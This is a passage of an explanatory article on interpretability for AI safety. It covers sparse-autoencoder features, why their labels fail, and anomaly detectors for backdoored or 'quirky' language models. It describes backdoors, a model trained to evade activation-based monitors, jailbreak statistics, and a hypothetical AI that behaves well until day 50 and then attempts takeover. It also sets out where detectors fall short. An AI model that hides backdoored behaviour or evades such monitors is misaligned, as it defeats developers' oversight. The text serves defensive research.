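# Using discovered internal features for AI safety without naming them

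## What internal features are, and what naming one adds

A language model, the kind of neural network behind a chatbot, runs on billions of numerical weights. Its developers set those weights by training, not by hand, so nobody can look up what a given part does. Interpretability researchers try to find out, and features are one of the main things they extract. A feature is a component of the network's internal state, usually a direction, that recurs across many inputs. Researchers can extract features in bulk without deciding in advance what to look for, and one extraction may yield millions. They usually then give each feature a label, which is a description in words, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge".

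Safety work does not always involve naming features. A developer may want to know what a round of training changed in a model, or whether an input is causing something unusual inside it. To find out, they can count, rank, monitor, strengthen or remove features based only on what the features measurably do. This is functional use. It avoids the work of labelling and the risk of trusting a wrong label. It also has disadvantages, which are easier to explain after describing how features are found and named.

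### From activations to latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Gemma-2-9b, an open model from Google, has 3,584 activations per token in its main internal channel. That list can be treated as a point in a space with 3,584 axes, where a direction is a fixed mixture of the axes. Measuring how far a token's activations extend along a direction gives one number, and adding a multiple of the direction to the activations often shifts the model's output in a consistent way.

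Single axes, or neurons, make poor units of study because they often respond to several unrelated things. The favoured explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has axes by using directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat this as an unproven hypothesis and note that neurons can respond to mixed inputs even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. They also reserve the word "feature" for something that matches a human-interpretable concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, instead define a feature as a number computed from an input and a concept as a description in words, which allows for features that nobody has described.

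The standard extraction tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the activations of a large one as a sum of a few parts from a big dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with this recipe, in slightly simplified notation:

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

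$$\text{loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\, \|d_i\|$$

The encoder (the weights $w_i$ and $b_i$) takes the activations $x$ and computes a strength $z_i$ for each latent, with ReLU turning negative values into zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that latent's direction $d_i$ and adds a constant $c$ to produce a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises the loss, averaged over many tokens. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages having many latents active at once, and $\lambda$ sets how much this penalty counts relative to the error. The penalty includes the length $\|d_i\|$ because training could otherwise lower it by shrinking every strength and stretching every direction, with no gain in sparsity. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ latents with the largest strengths.

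The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and the reconstruction captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Roughly 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained to rebuild a network's activations from few parts, and the loss includes no words. Training doesn't guarantee that those parts are the ones the network computes with. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs find the true parts of artificial activations mixed from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others. Four SAE designs each captured 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth 43%, almost all of them frequent ones. This is a concern for safety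 because the behaviour worth catching may well be rare.

### How people label a latent

The oldest method of naming a latent is to read the text extracts that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues did this, and for one latent, essentially all of the strongest extracts were mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Another method uses the latent's effect on the model's output. The researcher multiplies the latent's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into scores for the next token, and lists the tokens whose scores rise most. A latent that promotes "but", "however" and "although" would get a label about contrast, whatever text had activated it. The list is more informative for latents near the end of the network, since later layers can change the effect of an early latent.

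Nobody can read examples for millions of latents, so a language model usually reads them and describes each latent. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a typical procedure. A model receives up to ten of the latent's strongest examples plus five from each quarter of its range of strengths, and writes a one-sentence description. A second model then sees only that sentence and a new extract, and predicts whether the latent is active. The score is an AUROC, the probability that the second model ranks a random extract that activates the latent above a random one that doesn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) object in *SAEVerbalizer* that descriptions inferred from examples are superficial, and instead train a model to write the description directly from the latent's direction.

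### How labels fail

A label based on a latent's strongest activations may not describe its weaker ones. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, also activated weakly for other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues are not very concerned about this, because the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. That is a fair answer for someone who wants to change that behaviour, but it is less reassuring for someone setting an alarm, because weak activations may be enough to trigger it.

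The opposite gap, where a latent stays off on text that fits its label, is worse. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model fifteen extracts that activated a latent, asked it for ten similar texts, and counted how many of those activated the latent. Out of 1,347 latents with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) activated on half or fewer of the new texts and 23 (2%) on a fifth or fewer. These shares are small, but a latent with this fault that was labelled "harmful requests" could miss half or more of the harmful requests it was used to catch. Human raters confirmed that the failures were not due to poor new texts. They judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples. The test uses no labels. In early trials, adding automatic descriptions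 to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because the descriptions were too general.

Some gaps in what a latent responds to follow no sensible boundary. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) presents a tool for inspecting labels. One expert who tried it found a latent in Gemma-2-9b that responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own latent. Each latent's label looked accurate until the expert compared the two.

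Other latents may have nothing for a label to describe, but a model that has to write a one-sentence label will generally write one anyway. Three experts each sorted about a hundred latents in that dictionary by hand, and a classifier extended each expert's judgements to the rest of the 16,384. This put 45–51% in the well-explained group and roughly 45% in a group whose examples showed no coherent pattern. These totals are rough, since most of the judgements came from a classifier that did badly in later checks. A firmer result comes from the 233 latents that at least one expert had sorted by hand, which one author, working with a language model, reviewed again more slowly. A rule based on scores alone had passed 58% of the patternless ones as well explained.

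There may be a pattern even if three people see none. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that a network reuses across contexts and that "need not admit a natural human description". *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) goes further and counts a latent as interpretable if a person can tell by intuition which texts activate it, even if they can't put the difference into words.

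Even a label that predicts well may describe something the network never learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on networks with random weights, and in many settings the label scores were close to those from trained networks. However, the latents from random networks mostly tracked single tokens, and in small models the trained networks scored clearly better. Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of the SAE itself at random values, or kept them close to random values, and label quality fell only from 0.90 to 0.87.

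This result also matters for functional use, because the same impaired SAEs scored 0.73 on a test of targeted edits to the model, against 0.72 for the properly trained ones. A successful intervention therefore doesn't prove that anyone has found a real part of the network. For some purposes that does not matter. For example, an alarm built on an arbitrary direction is still good if it goes off at the right times, though its track record is then the only reason to trust it.

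### Working without a name

Most operations on a latent need only its strength and its direction. A researcher can count the inputs on which it is active, or rank latents by any number, such as frequency, average strength, or effect on an output. To compare two models, a researcher runs the same texts through both and compares the strengths. This requires a dictionary that fits both models, such as a crosscoder (an SAE trained on two models at once). Thresholding flags any input on which a strength passes a set value. Retrieval finds the texts where a latent is strongest. Retrieval doesn't need a label, but a person who has just read ten extracts about bridges has formed one, even if they haven't written it down.

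Steering and ablation change the model while it runs. Steering adds a multiple of a latent's direction to the activations, $x' = x + \alpha d_i$, with a negative $\alpha$ to suppress the latent. Ablation replaces the latent's current strength $z_i$ with zero, $x' = x - z_i d_i$, or with its average $m_i$, $x' = x - (z_i - m_i)\, d_i$, which disturbs the model less. The latent was necessary for any behaviour that disappears under ablation. If a behaviour survives, other latents may be carrying the same information.

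SAEs have a mixed record at this when the target is known beforehand. Peng and colleagues review an evaluation in which the experimenters picked the latent that best predicted a given concept and raised its strength. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better. Peng and colleagues conclude that SAEs are more useful for discovering things nobody had specified, which also start out without names.

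### Four latents before and after fine-tuning

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions by training it further on a narrower set of examples. The same SAE fits the model before and after fine-tuning, and each of its directions has length one. The company measures the average activation of each of four latents in both versions of the model, using the same 1,000 texts.

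| Latent | Mean before | Mean after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.45 | +0.05 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.90 | +0.80 |
| C | 1.20 | 0.70 | −0.50 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.22 | +0.20 |

B ranks first and C second by size of change, but D ranks first by ratio, with an elevenfold rise against B's ninefold. The company therefore has to choose between the two measures before anyone has named a feature. Suppose it uses size and picks B.

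An alarm must use the value for each text rather than an average. In the original model, B exceeds 0.60 on 10 of the 1,000 texts, so an alarm threshold of 0.60 should give about 1% false alarms on similar material. In the fine-tuned model, B exceeds 0.60 on 640 of the same texts.

The company undoes the change by subtracting 0.80 times B's direction from the activations, which returns the average along that direction to its earlier value. The subtraction can also change the activations along other features' directions. If the directions of B and D have a cosine of 0.3, it lowers the activations along D's direction by 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, which is more than D had gained.

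With the subtraction in place, the answers are a third shorter. The company now knows which latent moved most, has a working detector for it, and knows that it affects the output. But it can't tell from the strengths or the directions whether the change was bad, or whether the shorter answers are an improvement. The table would look the same whether B carried apologies, step-by-step instructions, or promises of refunds that the company does not offer.

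### Three ways in for human concepts

Somebody has to supply that judgement from outside, and the obvious place to do it is the label. An employee reads the texts on which B is strongest, finds refund promises in them, and calls B "false promises". This is quick and gives the company a reason to act, but it has all the faults described above.

Human judgement can also enter through the reference data. The threshold of 0.60 came from texts and a model that the company took to be normal, which anomaly detection researchers call the trusted set. If fifty of those texts had already triggered false promises, with B at around 2, the threshold for 1% false alarms would have been near 2, and the alarm would have missed most of the cases it was meant to catch. Choosing a baseline model involves a similar judgement, because treating every departure from the original model as suspect assumes that the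 original was fine. C's high average in the original might be the fault that the fine-tuning was meant to fix, in which case a lower average would show that the fine-tuning had worked.

The last way a feature can acquire a name is through a grader, a person or model that scores outputs for a behaviour stated in words. In the steering evaluation that Peng and colleagues review, a language model judged whether each response was fluent, fitted the prompt and included the concept. The company could strengthen B step by step and have a grader count false promises. If the rate climbs from 2% to 40%, B now has a name, based on its effects on the output rather than on the texts that activate it. The name covers only what the grader's instructions describe, so if B also makes the answers rude, a grader that looks only for false promises will miss it.

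## Flagging unusual internal processing without explaining it

The alarm on latent B could catch only one kind of change, because it watched a single latent that the company had already found. Developers often can't say in advance what a failure will look like inside a model. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to catch such failures anyway, by comparing the processing behind each new output with the processing on a trusted set. It flags outputs that the model seems to have produced in a different way, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the usual processing or what replaced it.

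### Outputs produced for an unusual reason

Paul Christiano proposed the idea in November 2022, in joint work with Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains it with the example of a diamond in a vault. (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it has worked out internally.) A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. If the diamond stays in the vault, a good model will predict a picture of a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the cameras so that they still show it, the model will predict the same picture, but for a different reason. Xu said in a podcast interview that the diamond stands for people actually being safe, rather than only looking safe to the sensors (Filan, 2023).

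Suppose nobody tampered with the cameras in the trusted data. Then whatever leads the model to predict a visible diamond there is the normal reason. In ARC's notation, $f(x)$ is some measured property of the model's output on input $x$, such as whether it predicts a visible diamond, and $\mathbb{E}[f]$ is its average on trusted data. For a new input $x^*$, the detector should estimate how much of $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the same causes that make $f$ vary on trusted data. If those causes account for little of the difference, the input is a mechanistic anomaly.

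Flagging unusual internal processing differs from flagging unusual inputs, because a model can process a strange input in its usual way or an ordinary-looking input in a new way. Xu's example of the first case is a model that has learned to add and then receives larger numbers than it has ever seen. The model still adds them by the same method, so a good detector would not flag it. A backdoor can produce the second case. It is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger could be an everyday phrase that no filter for strange prompts would catch.

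*A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner, 2024) compares the approach to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a network computes its outputs, but without requiring humans to understand the computation. Suppose researchers traced and labeled every part of the network that matters when the cameras are accurate. If some other part then determined the output on a new input, they could raise an alarm without using the labels. A record of which parts normally matter, and how they normally depend on one another, would be enough.

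Researchers have no agreed definition of a mechanism or a reason. ARC hopes to supply one through a formal theory of explanation, but said in its proposal that it didn't yet have an adequate theory. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, written mostly by Jenner, suggests making progress on test cases in the meantime. Most practical detectors instead assume that when a model works in an unusual way, its activations will be statistical outliers, which may be false for any given failure.

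### Fitting a distribution to trusted activations

The standard procedure is short:

1. Collect a trusted set of inputs.
2. Run the model on them and record its activations at one or more layers.
3. Fit a probability distribution to those activations. The simplest choice is a Gaussian, which needs only the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a table of how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together.
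4. Run the model on a new input, record the same activations $x$, and compute how far they lie from the fitted distribution. This is the anomaly score.
5. Flag the input if its score is above a threshold, chosen from the false alarm rate on trusted inputs as it was for latent B.

Xu compares this to a factory that doesn't know what a faulty widget looks like but knows that most widgets are fine. It could measure each widget and reject any that is several standard deviations from average on two or more measurements. The usual score for activations is a little cleverer, because it also considers which combinations of measurements are normal. This is the Mahalanobis distance:

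$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (x-\mu)}$$

Take an invented model with only two activations. On trusted inputs they average 5 and 3, each has a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they tend to rise and fall together. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

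Input P produces activations of 7 and 5, each 2 above its average. Input Q produces 6.5 and 1.5, so the first is 1.5 above its average and the second is 1.5 below.

$$d(P)^2 = \frac{2^2 + 2^2 - 2(0.8)(2)(2)}{0.36} = 4.4, \qquad d(P) = 2.1$$

$$d(Q)^2 = \frac{1.5^2 + 1.5^2 + 2(0.8)(1.5)(1.5)}{0.36} = 22.5, \qquad d(Q) = 4.7$$

Q is closer to average than P on each activation separately, and the factory's rule would reject P first. But Q's Mahalanobis distance is more than twice as large, because the two activations have moved in opposite directions. If the trusted activations are Gaussian, about 11% of trusted inputs lie further out than P, and only about 1 in 77,000 lie further out than Q. A threshold of 3.03 would flag Q and pass P, with false alarms on 1% of trusted inputs.

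This is harder in real models. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 activations per token in its main channel, so its covariance matrix contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers, too many to estimate accurately from a small trusted set. Researchers sometimes keep only the directions with the most variance, or ignore the correlations. Ignoring the correlation would be a mistake in the example above, because P would then score higher than Q.

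The calculation uses no labels or list of bad behaviours, but it also ignores how the activations lead to the output. An input can be an outlier because the model is processing it differently or merely because its subject is unfamiliar, and the distance alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Tests on quirky models

The most thorough comparison of such detectors comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to be "quirky", meaning that they should answer correctly when the prompt contains an "Alice-like" character name but follow a faulty rule when it contains a "Bob-like" one. The reported results cover ten tasks. Five are arithmetic, and the others concern city populations, cities' hemispheres, science questions, the sentiment of a text, and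 whether one sentence follows from another.

The trusted set contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained hard questions with twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names. A good detector therefore had to accept harder questions and new names as normal while flagging the Bob-like cases, even though it had seen no Bob-like cases beforehand.

The extra names were added because, in an earlier version of the task, every normal prompt said "Alice" and every quirky one said "Bob", which let a detector do well by picking up the missing "Alice" in the activations. With more names, detection got worse or stayed the same on every task except modular addition, and on many it got much worse. Some of the earlier success evidently came from detecting an unusual word in the input rather than an unusual way of answering. The new version reduces this problem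 but doesn't eliminate it, because a quirky model must still represent which kind of name it has read.

Johnston and colleagues tried many kinds of measurement, the simplest being the activations themselves. Attribution measurements use gradients to estimate how much ablating particular components would change the model's preference between "Yes" and "No". These come closer to capturing a reason, because they concern what drives the answer. A related measurement, probe shift, estimates how much the same ablations would change the output of a small classifier trained to predict the model's answer from its activations. They also tried a detector based on an SAE, which counted the latents that were active on a test input but had never been active on the trusted set.

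The main alternative to Mahalanobis distance for scoring inputs was the local outlier factor, which compares how sparse the trusted examples are around a new input with how sparse they are around its nearest neighbours. Both can score each input as it arrives. Other rules use the whole unlabelled test batch. One of these, quantum entropy, gives extra weight to directions in which the batch varies more than the trusted set did. The table gives the average AUROC across tasks for some of these detectors.

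| Measurement and scoring rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| SAE, count of unseen latents | no result | 0.737 |
| Activations, quantum entropy (whole batch) | 0.936 | 0.791 |

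These averages are well above guessing, but scores vary widely by task and model. On Llama, the best one-at-a-time detector scored 1.000 on all five arithmetic tasks and between 0.558 and 0.741 on the other five. On the population task, the best such detector scored 0.987 for Mistral and 0.581 for Llama. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks.

Some of Llama's results are poor because fine-tuning failed to give it the quirk on the hemisphere and science tasks, so there was no anomaly to find. Its averages still seem to include those tasks, because the ten separate scores for the local outlier factor average exactly 0.762. Without those two tasks, the average is 0.81. But Llama did learn the quirk on the population and sentiment tasks, where the same detector scored only 0.581 and 0.488.

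An accident in the data contributed to another failure, on the science task. More than 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true", and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", so every test question was unlike the trusted set, whether or not the quirk was involved. On Mistral, which had learned the quirk, no one-at-a-time detector scored above 0.642. The reversal can't fully explain this, because the population task had a similar one and the detectors still worked on Mistral.

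The most encouraging result comes from questions where the correct method and the faulty rule give the same answer, so checking the output can't distinguish them. Mahalanobis distance on Mistral scored 0.828 on those questions, slightly better than its 0.790 on questions where the answers differed. The detector was responding to something other than a wrong answer, whether that was the faulty rule or the kind of name that triggered that rule.

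Attribution has been disappointing, even though it should have an advantage in finding unusual reasons for a model's output. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, an earlier report on the project, had already found that no attribution-based detector consistently beat baselines that looked only at activations. In the 2025 results, attribution performs about as well as activations on Mistral and worse on Llama. It sometimes scored modestly above chance where activations gave no signal, but simply combining the two didn't improve the averages.

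The earlier report also found that scoring entire batches worked better than scoring inputs one by one, which is consistent with quantum entropy's lead in the table. A group of similar anomalies is easier to recognise than a single one. This helps a developer who is cleaning training data, but not one who needs to stop the first harmful action in deployment, because there is no batch yet.

### Counting active latents

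The SAE detector in that experiment did about as well as Mahalanobis distance on Llama. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (ICML 2026), Suresh, Stanley and colleagues take the idea of counting further. They reason that an SAE trained on familiar activations should need few latents to describe familiar inputs. If an input produces unfamiliar activations, the SAE should need more latents to describe them, reconstruct them less accurately, or both.

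Suresh and colleagues first tested this on a model with 25 million parameters trained only on clean, simple stories. Its training text should have contained no typos, so any typo would be new to it. They put single-character typos into a growing share of the words and counted the distinct latents active over each text. The count rose almost linearly, and with a typo in every word the SAE at layer 6 used nearly 30% more latents than on the clean text. This method needs an SAE trained with a sparsity penalty, because one that always keeps the $k$ largest latents would give the same count for every token.

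They also combined the two signs of trouble in one number, the energy score:

$$F(x) = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

The first term is the SAE's reconstruction error divided by $s$, the median error on the training data. The second adds up the latents' strengths $z_i$, weighted by how rarely each latent is active. The share of the training data on which latent $i$ is active is $p_i$. A latent active on 10% of the training data has a weight of 2.2, and one active on 0.1% has a weight of 6.9.

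The score doesn't require any latent to have a meaning, or even a second training run to produce the same latents. But it seems weaker at flagging single inputs than the 30% figure suggests. With typos in half the words, the average energy was 568.7, compared with 527.9 for the same texts without typos. With typos in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped heavily with those of clean text. A small shift in the average is enough to show that a large collection of texts is unusual, but not to identify a single unusual text reliably.

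Suresh and colleagues then tested Llama 3.1 8B. Typos in 5% of the words lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 66.7% to 51.0%, and the number of active latents rose as typos became more common. The researchers call the extra latents "spurious concepts". The count alone doesn't show that the extra latents caused the mistakes, since typos could produce both.

The most safety-relevant result is about jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusal to help with harmful requests. Suresh and colleagues ran 9,938 of them through Llama and had another language model judge which ones succeeded. They then took the 100 latents whose activity was most correlated with success. On average, 10.2 of these were active on successful jailbreaks and 5.3 on failed ones. Some gap is expected, because they chose the latents for their correlation with success, and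 that choice relied on the judge. The total number of active latents was also higher for successful jailbreaks, which is more interesting because the total can be computed without a judge.

They also used the latents to repair the model, fine-tuning it to move its latent strengths on successful jailbreaks towards the average for failed ones. On 1,988 held-out prompts, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46% to 7%, while accuracy on MMLU dropped by only 0.09%. Nobody had to interpret the latents, although the grader had again decided which prompts were successes.

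The two SAE experiments seem to differ on whether latents add anything to plain activations, but they measured different kinds of correlation. Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between Mahalanobis distance and their count of unseen latents. This compares how well the two detectors did across tasks and layers, so it means that they succeeded and failed in the same places. Suresh and colleagues found a correlation of less than 0.09 in absolute value between Mahalanobis distance and their energy score. This compares the scores of individual texts, all with the same rate of typos. Two detectors could agree on which tasks are easy and still rank the inputs within a task differently. The energy score also includes reconstruction error, which the count of unseen latents leaves out, so the energy score may carry new information, but nobody has yet shown that this helps on the quirky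 models.

### Perturbing the weights

Attackers can evade detectors that rely on activations, so Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, also at ICML, use the model's loss, which measures how poorly it predicts a given answer. They make many copies of the model with slightly altered weights and track how the loss on different inputs changes from copy to copy. If two inputs rely on the same internal mechanism, an alteration that damages it should raise the loss on both, while the losses on inputs that rely on different mechanisms should vary independently. The method flags test inputs whose loss doesn't vary with the loss on trusted inputs.

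The correct answer to a test input is usually unknown, so the method uses the answer $\hat{y}$ that the original model gave. The score is

$$\mathrm{Det}(x) = \mathrm{Agg}_{z \in D_T}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{w}\big(\ell(z; w),\ \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big)\Big]$$

where $D_T$ is the trusted set, $w$ ranges over the altered weights, and $\ell$ is the loss. The covariance measures how far the two losses move together, and Agg combines the results for all the trusted inputs into one number, by default their average. In practice Lyons Keenan and colleagues mostly replace the covariance with a correlation, because losses on anomalous inputs tend to swing more widely and can distort it. A low score is the suspicious one, unlike with Mahalanobis distance.

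With four altered copies and invented losses, the calculation looks like this:

| Input | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation with trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted input | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | |
| Test input R | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Test input S | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.14 |

R passes and S is flagged, even though S's losses are of an ordinary size.

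There is a theoretical argument for why this should work on backdoors. In some directions, changing the weights quickly spoils the model's normal behaviour, and in others it makes almost no difference. A backdoor that relied on sensitive directions would damage normal performance, and ordinary testing would probably reveal it. A well-hidden one should therefore sit mostly in the insensitive directions. For small changes to the weights, the covariance is approximately

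$$\mathrm{Cov} \approx \nabla\ell(z)^\top\, (\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}\, \nabla\ell(x, \hat{y})$$

where each gradient $\nabla\ell$ gives the direction in which changing the weights raises that input's loss fastest. $H$ describes how sharply the trusted loss curves in each direction, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how far the altered copies stray from the original. If one gradient lies wholly in sensitive directions and the other wholly in insensitive ones, the product is zero. Real gradients overlap, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation isn't strictly valid for neural networks, so the argument is better as an intuition than as a guarantee.

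Their main test used BackdoorBench, a collection of image classifiers with planted backdoors. It rates defences by a Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER):

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{acc}}) + 1}{2}$$

$\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}$ is how much the defence reduces the attack's success rate, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{acc}}$ is how much it reduces accuracy on clean images. A defence that does nothing gets a rating of 0.5. One that cuts attack success from 100% to 5% and lowers accuracy by three percentage points gets 0.96. With backdoor triggers in 5% of the training images, the best one-at-a-time version of functional attribution averaged 0.93 across seven attacks and four datasets, and the next best method averaged 0.83. With triggers in only 0.1% of the images, the figures fell to 0.63 and 0.59. For each detector, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used the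 threshold that gave the highest rating. That allows a fair comparison between detectors, but a defender who doesn't know which images are attacks couldn't choose the threshold that way.

They also planted backdoors in two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The trigger was a fixed marker in the prompt in the simpler cases and a biography implying that the user was a software engineer in a harder one. The last model in the table was trained to evade activation-based detectors. The figures are AUROCs after the longest training in each setting.

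| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed marker, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed marker, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's profession | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to evade detection | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The lead in the last two rows is large. However, whenever these backdoors were triggered, the model replied with the same hostile sentence, which a simple text filter could have caught. The method scores the model's own answer, so some of the separation may come from the strange answer rather than from unusual processing that led to it. The image tests are closer to the diamond problem, because a backdoored image receives an ordinary label, such as "airplane", that real photographs of aeroplanes also receive. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tried the method on EleutherAI's quirky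 models and report that it separated the characters' different ways of answering.

The method needs one model and a small trusted set, whereas monitors built from weight changes also need the model's weights from before fine-tuning. Its main drawback is the amount of computation. An activation-based detector typically needs one run of the model per input, while functional attribution needs a run on every altered copy. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using an activation-based detector with a low threshold to pick out candidates, and functional attribution to check them. This saves computing time, but functional attribution can't catch attacks that the first detector misses.

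### Unusual is not the same as harmful

All of these methods measure departure from a reference, but developers want to know about harm. The methods can flag harmless departures and miss harmful processing that stays close to the reference.

Harmful behaviour may not involve unusual internal processing. Filan described to Xu an AI that checks the date every day, behaves well until day 50, and then tries to take over. It follows the same plan on day 50 as on every other day, so it isn't obvious that its reasoning has changed. Xu replied that a proper explanation of the AI's good behaviour in training would have to include the fact that the date check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result is different, so the explanation no longer applies and the detector should raise an alarm. Xu acknowledged that this rule would flag too much, because a model trained entirely before 2024 would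 also set off the alarm the first time it read a date in 2024.

His reply also assumes that the trusted set is clean. As with latent B, contamination can hide harmful behaviour. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that their method's performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the backdoor's trigger. That is reassuring about a few planted examples, but less so about harmful behaviour that is present throughout the model's ordinary behaviour.

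Unusual behaviour may be harmless or even desirable. If a meteor were heading for Earth, people would want an AI to do something it had never done before. ARC itself points out that if nobody tried to rob the vault during training, a clever new defence against a robber would look as suspicious as tampering with the cameras. Vaniver, commenting on Christiano's post, thought that wanting an AI to act for unusual reasons was the typical important case. Milder versions of this problem appear in the experiments, where a typo raises the latent count, and hard science questions with the answer "false" confused detectors trained on easy ones with the answer "true".

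False alarms matter a great deal when harm is rare. If 10 out of a million requests are harmful, a detector that catches all 10 with a false alarm rate of 1% will flag about 10,010 requests, of which 99.9% are harmless.

Xu proposes treating two situations separately. If new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted set, the detector can flag any mechanism it hasn't seen before. He estimates that with a million trusted examples, the false alarm rate should be around one in a million, because any mechanism much more common than that would already have appeared among them. This would help catch rare, disastrous failures. But the detector would have to recognise mechanisms that appeared in the trusted set, and the results on quirky models fall far short of that.

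Xu and Christiano would handle changes in the world by narrowing what the detector examines. In Xu's phrase, the diamond should appear on camera "for the normal reason", but it may be in the vault for any reason. Suppose the vault has a camera and a scale, and a diamond is present in half of the training examples. If each sensor reported a diamond half the time, independently of the other, both would report one in 25% of cases. Instead, both report one in 50% of cases, because a real diamond sets off both. A new way of defending the diamond leaves that common cause in place, so the detector should accept it. Tampering sets off each sensor separately, so the normal explanation for their agreement no longer holds.

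This is a good answer in principle, because it allows new actions while still catching faked results. But it requires breaking a model's computation into separate reasons, and ARC put the approach mostly on hold until it had a better account of explanation. Mahalanobis distance and latent counts don't distinguish new actions from faked results. Functional attribution comes somewhat closer, since it measures only what affects the model's answer, but it too would probably flag a correct answer the model reached by an unfamiliar route.

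ARC's fallback is to accept some false alarms and have people examine the flagged cases. A developer could shut the system down and retrain it on whatever set off the alarm. ARC concedes that this may not be enough if the shutdown would be a disaster, or if nobody can tell whether the flagged behaviour was bad. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* suggests using interpretability at this stage. Many detectors can identify the direction in which the activations were unusually large, and a researcher could then try to work out what that direction represents. The developer would still need names, but only for the few directions behind an alarm.

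## Watching the directions that fine-tuning adds to a model

The detectors in the previous section search a model's activations for anything unusual. A developer who also has the model from before fine-tuning can narrow the search, because subtracting the old weights from the new ones shows what fine-tuning changed. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) extract the directions in which this difference is largest and flag inputs that activate them to an unusual degree.

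The method suits open models, whose developers often publish the weights but not the training data. The weights contain a backdoor even if no one looking for it knows the trigger, but a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text is unlikely to have a latent for the backdoor if that text never contains the trigger.

### Singular vectors of a weight difference

A weight matrix $W$ turns a list of activations $a$ into a new list $Wa$. Fine-tuning changes the output for the same $a$ by $\Delta W a$, where $\Delta W = W_{\text{post}} - W_{\text{base}}$. In a real model $\Delta W$ has millions of entries, and the singular value decomposition splits it into simple components:

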